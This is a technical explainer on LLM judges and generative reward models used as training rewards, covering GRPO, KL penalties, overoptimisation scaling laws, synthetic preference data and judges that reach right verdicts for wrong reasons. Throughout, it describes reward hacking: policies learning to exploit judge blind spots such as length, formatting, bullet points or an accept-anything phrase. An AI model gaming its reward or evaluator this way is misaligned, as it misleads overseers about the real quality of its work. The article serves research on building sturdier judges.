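# LLM judges and generative reward models under optimisation pressure: how policies exploit them and how training can weaken them

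## Language models as judges and as rewards

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually ones written by another language model. Some judges are ordinary chat models with a grading instruction in the prompt, and others have been further trained on examples of good verdicts. Developers first used judges to score chatbots on benchmarks. They later began using the verdicts as rewards in training, so that a model learns to write answers the judge rates highly. A judge used this way is called a generative reward model, and the model that learns from it is called the policy.

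Moving a judge from benchmarking to training matters because benchmark scores don't change the model's answers. Training uses the judge's scores many thousands of times, and each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well, including answers the judge scored highly by mistake.

### Four judging formats

Suppose a user asks how many minutes pass between 09:40 and 13:05, and wants an explanation that a ten-year-old could follow. Answer A counts 20 minutes to 10:00, 180 to 13:00 and 5 to 13:05, and correctly gives 205. Answer B is warmer and twice as long. It praises the question, counts four hours to 13:40, then subtracts 25 minutes for the overshoot instead of 35, and wrongly gives 215. Four common kinds of judge might grade the pair as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

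| Format | What the judge reads | What it outputs | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | The prompt and one answer | One number, no text | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise verdict | The prompt and both answers | A written comparison, then A, B or tie | 1 | 0 |
| Pointwise grade | The prompt and one answer | A whole number from 0 to 9, sometimes after written reasoning | 8 | 3 |
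| Reference check | The prompt, one answer and the reference answer, 205 | Match or no match | 1 | 0 |

The scalar score comes from a scalar reward model, a language model modified to output a single number per answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which an annotator picked a winner, with the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, not on their absolute level. Scores of 1.8 for A and 0.6 for B give a predicted 77 per cent chance that an annotator would pick A, and scores of 11.8 and 10.6 give the same prediction.

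Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reprints an influential early prompt for pairwise verdicts, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the judge to compare the two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, explain the comparison briefly, and then give its verdict as a letter in double square brackets. It also tells the judge to disregard the answers' order and length, and a judge that fails to do so may well pick B.

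In most of their experiments for *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the judge grade answers from 0 to 9. Whole numbers are coarse as rewards, so they used the expected grade, which is the sum of each possible grade times the probability the judge gives it. A judge that puts probability 0.1 on a 6, 0.6 on a 7 and 0.3 on an 8 gives a reward of 7.2. They preferred grades to pairwise verdicts because grading takes fewer judgements. Eight answers to one prompt need eight grades, but comparing every pair would take 28 comparisons. They also compared reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before the verdict, with non-reasoning judges, which give the verdict immediately.

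A verifier is a judge that decides whether an answer matches a reference or meets a stated criterion. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. A few lines of code can often check this, but a language model is useful when a correct answer, such as "three hours and 25 minutes", can be written in many ways. The reference check in the table doesn't test whether a ten-year-old could follow the explanation, which is half of what the user asked for.

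### Why written verdicts serve as rewards

Developers do not need a judge when a rule can settle correctness, as when unit tests run the code or a script compares two numbers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), notes that such checkers need problems with an accessible right answer, and that many of them check only the final result, not the steps. Essays, advice and summaries have no reference answer. The older solution was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers collect human preferences and train a scalar reward model on them. Human comparisons are expensive, though, and Lambert attributes the turn to LLM judges to that expense.

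Reasoning models gave developers another reason to use language models as judges. A verdict can be checked against a label, so developers can train a judge with the same methods that improved models at mathematics, and can then use more computation on each verdict. It is less clear whether written verdicts are better than scalar scores. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks. The survey finds that generative models usually do better on some reasoning tasks when both kinds start from the same base model, especially when picking the best of several answers. Both findings can be true, since the survey's comparison holds the base model fixed and the benchmarks compare whatever models are available.

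Reasoning judges require considerable compute. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, they ran on four machines with eight A100 processors each, as much hardware as the policy's own training used. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler problem. When an AI judge replaces the human annotators, the policy learns from another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

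### Policy optimisation, step by step

The algorithm that Liu, Yu and colleagues used to train their policies is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One round runs like this:

1. The policy samples a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt; Liu and colleagues used eight.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward.
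3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. An update to the policy's weights makes every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule stops the push once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction.
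5. The altered policy samples answers to new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, the rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = 2.65, and each rejected answer has −0.125 / 0.331 = −0.38. If the judge accepts four of the eight, the advantages are +1 for accepted answers and −1 for rejected ones. If all eight receive the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to this part of the update.

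*OR Else* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the formula's denominator to prevent division by zero, and notes that the convention for the standard deviation affects the estimate. For example, dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation lowers the lone accepted answer's advantage from 2.65 to 2.47. A larger disagreement is over whether to divide by the standard deviation at all, since doing so gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always fails or almost always passes. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, which leaves the lone accepted answer with an advantage of 0.875. Lambert points out that omitting it has a drawback, because the policy may have most to learn from a hard prompt with one success among many failures.

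That argument assumes the one success is real, but the formula treats a rare success and a rare mistake by the judge alike. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the judge has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, meaning it accepts one in a hundred wrong or empty answers. If its errors are independent, it will accept at least one answer in about 8 per cent of such groups. In nearly all of those groups it accepts only one answer, which gets the full 2.65 and is the only one the policy is pushed to imitate.

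### The KL penalty and best-of-n selection

Developers have a standard way to keep a policy from straying too far from where it began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and its starting point π₀ it is the average, over answers y that the policy writes, of log π(y) − log π₀(y). It is zero when the two models behave identically. Training with a KL penalty maximises

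average reward − λ × KL(π, π₀)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). A high reward can therefore outweigh a low starting probability, and the smaller λ is, the more easily it does so.

The penalty discourages an exploit without ruling it out. Suppose an opening phrase makes the judge accept any answer, and the starting model uses it once in a thousand answers. A policy that always opens with the phrase, and otherwise writes as before, has a KL divergence from the starting model of log 1000, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At λ = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty subtracts 0.28 of a point from the objective above. Certain acceptance scores a whole point, so using the phrase raises the objective unless the judge was already accepting more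 than 72 per cent of the policy's answers. *DeepSeekMath* applies the penalty token by token inside the loss, so the sums differ there. Many recent training runs leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues did so by default, having seen no improvement from it.

Best-of-n selection optimises against a judge without any training. The model generates n answers, the judge scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the raw ones, with a KL divergence conventionally given as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and 10 for n = 60,000. Researchers like the method for experiments because it is simple and they don't have to estimate the divergence from the starting model.

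### Scaling laws for overoptimisation

Reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Experimenters cannot detect this from the reward alone, so they need two judges. The training judge supplies the reward. The reference judge, a stronger model or a panel of models, estimates true quality and never supplies the reward. Some papers call the reference judge the gold-standard judge.

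The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The OpenAI researchers wanted to measure how true quality changes during optimisation, but human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so they used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

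The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. To describe the curve they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. KL behaves like a squared distance, so its square root behaves like a distance. With R as the gain in gold score over the initial policy, the two laws are

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

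The constants α and β take different values in the two formulas and depend on the proxy, among other things. Roughly, α is the rate at which early optimisation raises the gold score, and β is the rate at which the gains decay. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails there.

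The best-of-n law was proposed using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the decline began later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the authors warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing the two.

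*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean law for how the amount of preference data affects optimisation. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a ceiling on the true gain that grows as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The paper compares optimisation to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where the best draw improves only very slowly as the number of draws grows. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover, so beyond a KL divergence of about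 log M they provide no information to guide further optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for proxies built on Qwen3 models. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in peak gold score across dataset sizes. A straight line in M explained 57.1 per cent. A plain logarithm did nearly as well as the predicted curve, at 99.0 per cent, so the results for that proxy give little reason to prefer one over the other. The returns from more data are small under both, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log M by only about 40 per cent. The tests used best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues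 leave policy training to future work.

All of these proxies were scalar reward models. Liu and colleagues applied the 2022 design to LLM judges, with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as training judges. They also inherited the design's limitation that quality is defined by the reference, in this case the reference judge's preferences. An answer that both judges wrongly rate highly therefore looks like a success. Gao and colleagues had already said that the main thing their set-up could not capture was the gap between their labels and what people want.

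### Three failures to keep apart

"The judge was wrong" can describe three different problems, and each calls for its own measurement.

A judge can make mistakes even on answers that were not written to please it. Static accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on a fixed set of answers, measures these errors. Optimising against a judge that makes them can still improve true quality. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting answers for a high score then produces a true gain equal to the apparent gain multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. The score therefore overstates the improvement, but true quality never falls. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real.

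A fall in quality needs another cause, most likely that the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors. Its answers drift towards kinds that the judge's training data barely covered, where scores no longer track quality. In the paper's example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. The paper attributes the decline in its curves mainly to this drift. It also describes its models as too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warns that the laws might break down once models can.

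A judge's accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide to this second problem. A judge that errs on 5 per cent of answers at random may be a safer reward than one that errs on 0.1 per cent, if the answers the second judge gets wrong all share a phrase the policy can learn to repeat. Liu and colleagues found that their judges' agreement with the reference judge on fixed answers did not accurately reflect how well the judges worked in policy training.

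Training may also make a judge worse. This is rarely a concern for a scalar reward model, whose output is meaningless before training. A chat model can already grade answers before judge training, so any loss of that ability shows only when the trained judge is compared with the original model. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues, on a task other than judging, that shows how large such a loss can be. They trained a model to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. On this test, fine-tuning on worked examples cut accuracy per step from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8 per cent. The fine-tuned model had improved on the absolute directions used in training, so a judge with the same defect would look better than before on any test set that resembled its training data.

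## How judges are trained on synthetic and distilled preferences

A training example for a pairwise judge has up to four parts: a prompt, two answers, a label that marks the better answer, and a rationale (the written reasoning that leads to the verdict). People can supply the labels, but most recent judges get at least some of these parts from language models, which write the answers and often the labels and rationales too. The judge can learn any pattern the models leave in the data that correlates with the right verdict, whether or not the pattern is related to quality.

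### Making one answer worse on purpose

Nobody has to label a pair of answers if it is built so that one is almost certain to be worse. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) built such pairs in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, using 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They had the open model Mixtral answer each prompt, then generated a closely related prompt with a different meaning and a good answer to it. This second answer became the losing answer to the original prompt.

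If the original question asks how many minutes there are between 09:40 and 13:05, the modified prompt might ask how many are left after a 20-minute break. A clear explanation that correctly answers the modified prompt with 185 would then be the worse answer to the original question.

A simpler method is to ask the model directly for a bad answer. Wang and colleagues trained a judge this way, and it scored 80.7 on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. The judge trained on altered prompts scored 83.8. Altered prompts probably worked better because a model told to write badly makes obvious mistakes, while an answer to a similar question is as fluent as the good one. The experiment did not test this explanation.

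*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000 WildChat pairs with altered prompts and 5,000 pairs from mathematics problems. The losing answers in the mathematics pairs were sampled solutions that reached the wrong result, so they contained mistakes a model had actually made.

Both methods gave large gains on RewardBench. Five rounds of training raised Llama 3 70B's score from 75.4 to 88.3 in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, and J1's reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 85.4 to 93.3. Agreement with human preferences improved much less. The *Self-Taught Evaluators* judge's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose from 77.8 to 78.9 per cent, and J1's accuracy on a large set of human votes rose from 65.9 to 66.3 per cent.

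Human votes are noisy, which may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4 reached only 79.1 per cent on the same MT-Bench comparison. Finding a planted flaw may also be a different skill from choosing between two ordinary answers. J1's results on JudgeBench count against this second explanation where correctness is at stake. JudgeBench pairs are GPT-4o's own answers to hard questions, and J1 raised the share judged correctly in both orders from 48.6 to 60.0 per cent.

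### Labels and reasoning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a judge on the verdicts, and often the reasoning, of a stronger model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) distilled only verdicts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each of 80,000 prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better one. The full collection of about 420,000 pairs also included 180,000 labelled by a program that checked answers to questions with known solutions.

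Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, also trained their judge on reasoning copied from other models. They prompted the judge to classify each task as chat or reasoning. For a chat task, the judge writes its own weighted criteria and applies them. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself before looking at the answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first set of rationales, and about a quarter of them were wrong, mostly on the harder chat tasks. Chen and colleagues gave the wrong ones to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdict, and o3 rewrote the reasoning to fit. This stage used fewer than 9,000 examples.

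The loss is the usual one for imitation, the negative log-likelihood:

L = −Σ log p(token t of the rationale and verdict | prompt, both answers, earlier tokens)

The loss sums over every token the teacher wrote. A rationale may have hundreds of tokens and the verdict only a few, so most of the loss concerns the teacher's wording.

A small amount of distilled reasoning may be enough to train a judge. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) started from 10,000 labelled pairs and kept those the judge got wrong at least once in three tries. After removing near-duplicates and checking accuracy, they had 707 pairs, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. Training on these alone raised Llama 3 8B from 68.8 to 76.5 on RewardBench, and Qwen2.5 7B from 77.4 to 80.0. Huang and colleagues think such models can already reason at length and that a few examples bring this out. Liu, Yu and colleagues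 also used distillation for the judges in their policy experiments.

### Filtering rationales by label

A developer with labels but no teacher can have the judge write its own rationales and keep only those that reach the right verdict. Wang and colleagues sampled 15 rationales per pair, picked one at random from those that matched the label, and discarded the pair if none did. They trained the judge with the same negative log-likelihood loss, applied only to the rationale and verdict. Mixtral wrote the rationales for the first round, so this judge did start with a teacher. In each later round, the judge from the previous round wrote them, and training restarted from the original Llama model.

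The filter checks only the verdict, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Take the earlier pair of answers, where A is brief and gives the correct 205 minutes, and B is warm and long and gives 215. The label is A. Suppose the judge writes 100 rationales:

- 30 work through the subtraction and choose A.
- 35 ignore the arithmetic and choose A because it is concise.
- 35 ignore the arithmetic and choose B because it is friendly.

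The filter removes the last group and keeps 65 rationales. More than half of these (35) ignore the only thing that makes A better, and the judge trains on them as examples of good judging. The filter still helps, since it raises the share of rationales that check the arithmetic from 30 to 46 per cent. It would help far more if the task were to find the number of minutes, because a guess would rarely be 205, whereas a guess between two answers is right half the time. With 15 attempts at each pair, a judge that guesses every time will fail to match the label on only one pair in 32,768, so almost every pair it can't judge will enter the training set with a rationale that reached the right verdict by luck.

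Repeating the process can remove most of the guesses. If each new judge reproduced the mix of rationales it was trained on, the share that checks the arithmetic would rise from 30 to 93 per cent after five rounds. This assumes the careless rationales are right only half the time. If the more concise answer is instead the better one in 90 per cent of the training pairs, rationales based on concision pass the filter 90 per cent of the time, and five rounds raise the careful share to only 42 per cent. Concision would then be a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right verdict in the training data without being the reason for it. Filtering by label is much worse at removing shortcuts than at removing random errors.

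Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, also used the rationales that fail the filter. Their judge, Con-J, started as Qwen2 7B. For each pair it wrote eight rationales, which they sorted by whether the verdict matched a human label. They matched right ones with wrong ones and trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

−log σ( η [ log π(j⁺)/π₀(j⁺) − log π(j⁻)/π₀(j⁻) ] )

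where j⁺ is a rationale with the right verdict, j⁻ is one with the wrong verdict, π is the judge, π₀ is the model before training and η is a constant. This has the same form as the loss for a scalar reward model, with the change in a rationale's log-probability in place of the score. They added the imitation loss with a weight of one in a million. Mahan and colleagues' *Generative Reward Models* (2024) trained on pairs of rationales in a similar way.

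The wrong rationales turned out to matter a great deal:

| Training of Qwen2 7B | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of right rationales only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Full Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

The figures are the percentage of verdicts that match the human labels. Ye and colleagues suggest that imitation helps so little because right and wrong rationales share most of their wording, so the judge learns the common pattern. Chance may also be part of the reason. On creative writing, the untrained judge was barely better than a coin toss, so many of the rationales with the right verdict must have reached it by chance. Imitation worked well in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, but with a model ten times larger and a different test.

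The hints in the table are used for pairs on which all eight rationales reach the same verdict. Ye and colleagues told the model which answer was better and asked for a rationale to match, once with the correct label and once with the wrong one. In one version of *Think-J*, Huang and colleagues similarly had a second model write rationales for verdicts it was given. Hints improve coverage, but they leave the filter with nothing to test, because each rationale is written to fit a given verdict.

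In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built on Gemma 2 27B, on rationales sampled with and without the label in the prompt. They dropped rationales with wrong scores and, when sampling without the label, also dropped prompts the model always got right. They report that rationales written with the label "sometimes shortcut the generated critique", especially on reasoning tasks. These rationales still helped, but less than those written without the label. Leaving them out of this stage lowered the average benchmark score from 68.8 to 68.0, while leaving out the others lowered it to 67.4.

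### Rewarding only the verdict

Reinforcement learning does not need stored rationales. In GRPO, the judge is the policy, and it writes several rationales for the same pair and receives a reward for each. RM-R1 and *Reward Reasoning Model* give a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it does not, while J1 gives 1 or 0. This is outcome-only training because the reward does not depend on the content of the rationale.

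GRPO computes the same advantages whether wrong verdicts receive zero or a negative reward. If five of seven verdicts are right, each right one has an advantage of +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with and without a negative reward for wrong verdicts and found small differences in both directions on most benchmarks. Those differences probably reflect variation between runs, unless some outputs were neither right nor wrong, for instance because they gave no verdict.

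Since the advantage applies to the rationale as well as the verdict, an unsound rationale that reaches the correct verdict by luck is reinforced as much as a sound one. Over many pairs, sound reasoning should still be reinforced more if it is right more often, but a shortcut that is right nearly as often gets almost the same average reward.

Two reward variants make it less likely that a judge is rewarded for a lucky guess. One of J1's rewards requires the judge to pick the right answer in both orders of presentation. A judge that guesses independently each time earns this reward on a quarter of pairs, and one that always picks the first answer never earns it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, this raised the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0 to 45.4 per cent. DeepSeek-GRM scores each answer from 1 to 10 and earns +1 only if the best answer scores higher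 than all the others. With four answers instead of two, a random choice would succeed at most a quarter of the time.

RM-R1 shows how much each training stage adds. Qwen2.5 32B scored 85.8 on RewardBench before training. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5. Adding a prompt with criteria and task types raised it to 90.8, and first training the model to copy the teachers' reasoning raised it to 91.4. Chen and colleagues also trained the same model to output only the verdict, and it scored 90.9, so reasoning made little difference on this benchmark. The difference was larger on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of real-world use, where the model scored 73.0 with reasoning and 65.9 without.

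Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison with 32-billion-parameter judges trained on the same data. Reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category from 90.9 to 98.3 per cent, but lowered it from 85.1 to 81.1 per cent on the harder chat questions. The base models were already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the judges started with reasoning patterns learned from a teacher model, even though Guo and colleagues supplied no rationales for judging.

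Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, dispute that verdict rewards are a good way to learn preferences. They tested the released 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, which scores 85.2 on RewardBench, on three other preference datasets. It was right on 62.7 per cent of pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2 per cent for instruction following and 55.0 per cent for mathematics. Further training on each dataset barely changed these figures. A scalar reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 69.2, 58.7 and 77.2 per cent.

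Their explanation is that the verdict reward ignores how far the judge is from ranking a pair correctly. In their alternative, the judge reasons about each answer separately, and the score is the probability that it would then answer "Yes" when asked if the answer is good. If p⁺ is the average score for the preferred answer and p⁻ the average for the other, each pair's update is weighted by p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻), which is large when the judge has the order wrong. This method reached 70.4, 61.4 and 85.4 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B. On the smaller Llama model, removing the weight lowered accuracy in mathematics from 81.6 to 62.1 per cent. These are small judges on three datasets, but the results for RM-R1 suggest that a RewardBench gain does not necessarily mean a general improvement in judging.

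### What a judge can inherit

The teacher's errors are the most obvious thing a judge can inherit, but the evidence for this is indirect. When GPT-4o labels a pair wrongly, the reward in *Reward Reasoning Model* favours the wrong verdict. Wrong labels can be common on some tasks. On Ye and colleagues' data, GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 74.8 per cent of mathematics pairs but only 55.6 per cent of creative-writing pairs. Random errors may largely cancel out over many examples, but a consistent preference, such as for a certain tone, would not. None of these papers traces a particular error from teacher to judge.

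The same is true of RM-R1's rewritten rationales. Giving o3 the right verdict guarantees that the rationale reaches that verdict, but not that its reasons are good. If the label is wrong, the prompt asks o3 to justify a wrong verdict. DeepSeek-GRM's hinted rationales show that this kind of prompt can produce poor reasoning, although Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of that reasoning the trained judge kept.

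Traces of how the worse answer was made are easier to document. Chen and colleagues found one in the popular Skywork Reward Preference 80K dataset. In about 30 per cent of the pairs, the rejected answer contained a stray formatting token that marks the start of a chat message, and the preferred answer did not. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the preferred ones had a single turn. A judge could label all of these pairs correctly from the token alone. Chen and colleagues removed them before training. Guo and colleagues report using 80,000 Skywork pairs, roughly the size of the whole dataset, so their judges were probably trained on them.

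The cue was in the data. It is safe to infer that a judge would learn it, but Chen and colleagues did not test this by training a second judge with the tainted pairs left in. The altered prompts in *Self-Taught Evaluators* could introduce a subtler cue. Every losing answer there responds to a different question, so a judge can identify it by checking whether it is on topic, without checking whether it is correct. No experiment has isolated this effect either.

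An experiment by Ye and colleagues provides direct evidence about answer style, because they planted the bias themselves. They used pairs of mathematics solutions in which the preferred one was right and the other wrong. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote the right answers in a conversational style and the wrong ones in a formal style. In another, it lengthened the right answers by repeating their content in different words. When every training pair carried the planted cue, all the judges exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on the training set.

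They then reversed the cue, so that the wrong answers were the conversational or longer ones. Con-J held up better than a scalar reward model trained on the same data. It also did significantly better than a version trained without rationales once more than 20 per cent of the training pairs contained the style cue, or more than 33 per cent contained the length cue. The versions with and without rationales performed about equally well on unaltered answers, so an ordinary test set would not have shown which relied more on style.

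## Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge trained only on its verdicts can earn full reward even when its reasoning is bad. In 2026 several groups measured how often this happens by checking judges' written reasons as well as their verdicts. They also trained judges on both and used those judges to train policies.

### Measuring the reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term spurious correctness for a correct verdict with an unsound justification. In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A sympathises and gives advice in a bulleted list, while answer B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers A, but only because a bulleted list is easier to scan. A policy trained against this judge could win by adding bullet points to a cold answer.

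To detect such cases, Lai and colleagues gave each pair a reference rationale, which explains why the better answer is better. A grading model picks out the decisive factors in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale names them. It fails a rationale that cites tone when the reference cites a calculation error, and also one that only calls an answer "more detailed". The measures are

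accuracy = correct verdicts / all pairs

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose reasons fail the check / correct verdicts

fidelity score = correct verdicts whose reasons pass the check / all pairs

The fidelity score therefore equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rewarded only for its verdicts, had an accuracy of 75.5 per cent and a spurious correctness of 46.9 per cent on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would judge 755 correctly, but its reasons would fail the check on about 354 of those, leaving about 401 correct verdicts with reasons that pass.

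Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a graded measure instead of a pass or fail. The authors, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, took 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs and had GPT-5 split the annotators' explanations into three to seven separate points per pair. The judge lists its own reasons, and another model scores from 0 to 1 how well they match the human points. The average result is called rationale consistency:

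RC = (1/N) Σ [ max over π of Σ s(i, j) ] / H

The outer sum runs over the N pairs. H is the number of human points for a pair, and s(i, j) measures how well the judge's reason j matches human point i. The matching π uses each point and each reason at most once, so a single vague reason can't count as a match for several points.

One test prompt asked for adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Annotators preferred answer B and gave four reasons, including that answer A broke the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 chose B and gave three of the four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but gave none of them. It credited B for its emoji and for a heading that said the adverts were under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters. Across the whole test the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower.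 The best of the 19 models tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well in training to protect its own goals. They don't imply such intent, and their experiments don't test for it.

### Same accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues compared two judges as rewards. One was Qwen3-14B without further training. The other was RRM-32B, the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, which learned from verdict rewards alone. Their accuracy was almost identical on three benchmarks, but their spurious correctness was not (all figures are percentages):

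| Measure | Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 |
| Accuracy | RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 |
| Spurious correctness | Qwen3-14B | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Spurious correctness | RRM-32B | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

Each judge then supplied the reward for a Qwen3-8B policy trained with PPO. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to one that another model had written in advance, and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the comparison answer also got −1, which limited the most obvious exploit.

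The reward rose steadily in both runs. The average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving for the policy trained against Qwen3-14B but collapsed for the policy trained against RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues plot the collapse but do not report the policy's final score.

The experiment is good evidence that a judge's accuracy on these benchmarks can fail to predict its effect on a policy trained with it. It is weaker evidence that bad reasons caused the collapse, because the two judges also differ in size, base model and training data. RRM-32B probably learned from the Skywork pairs in which a stray formatting token often marks the worse answer. Learning a shortcut like this could have led to both the poor reasons and the poor policy. Testing these explanations separately would require judges trained from the same base model on the same data.

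### How outcome-only training changes the reasons

Lai and colleagues trained such judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Under outcome-only training, the percentages changed as follows:

| Judge | Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | 74.1 → 75.5 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 65.2 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness | 40.0 → 46.9 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 36.9 → 45.7 |
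| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | 72.9 → 72.9 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 62.2 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Spurious correctness | 45.8 → 44.6 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 45.2 → 47.4 |

The larger judge became slightly more accurate while its reasons got worse on all three benchmarks. Per 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, it gained 14 correct verdicts but lost about 44 that were right for the right reason. The smaller judge's spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy rose enough that the share of pairs it judged correctly for the right reason still grew, from 62.4 to 66.1 per cent.

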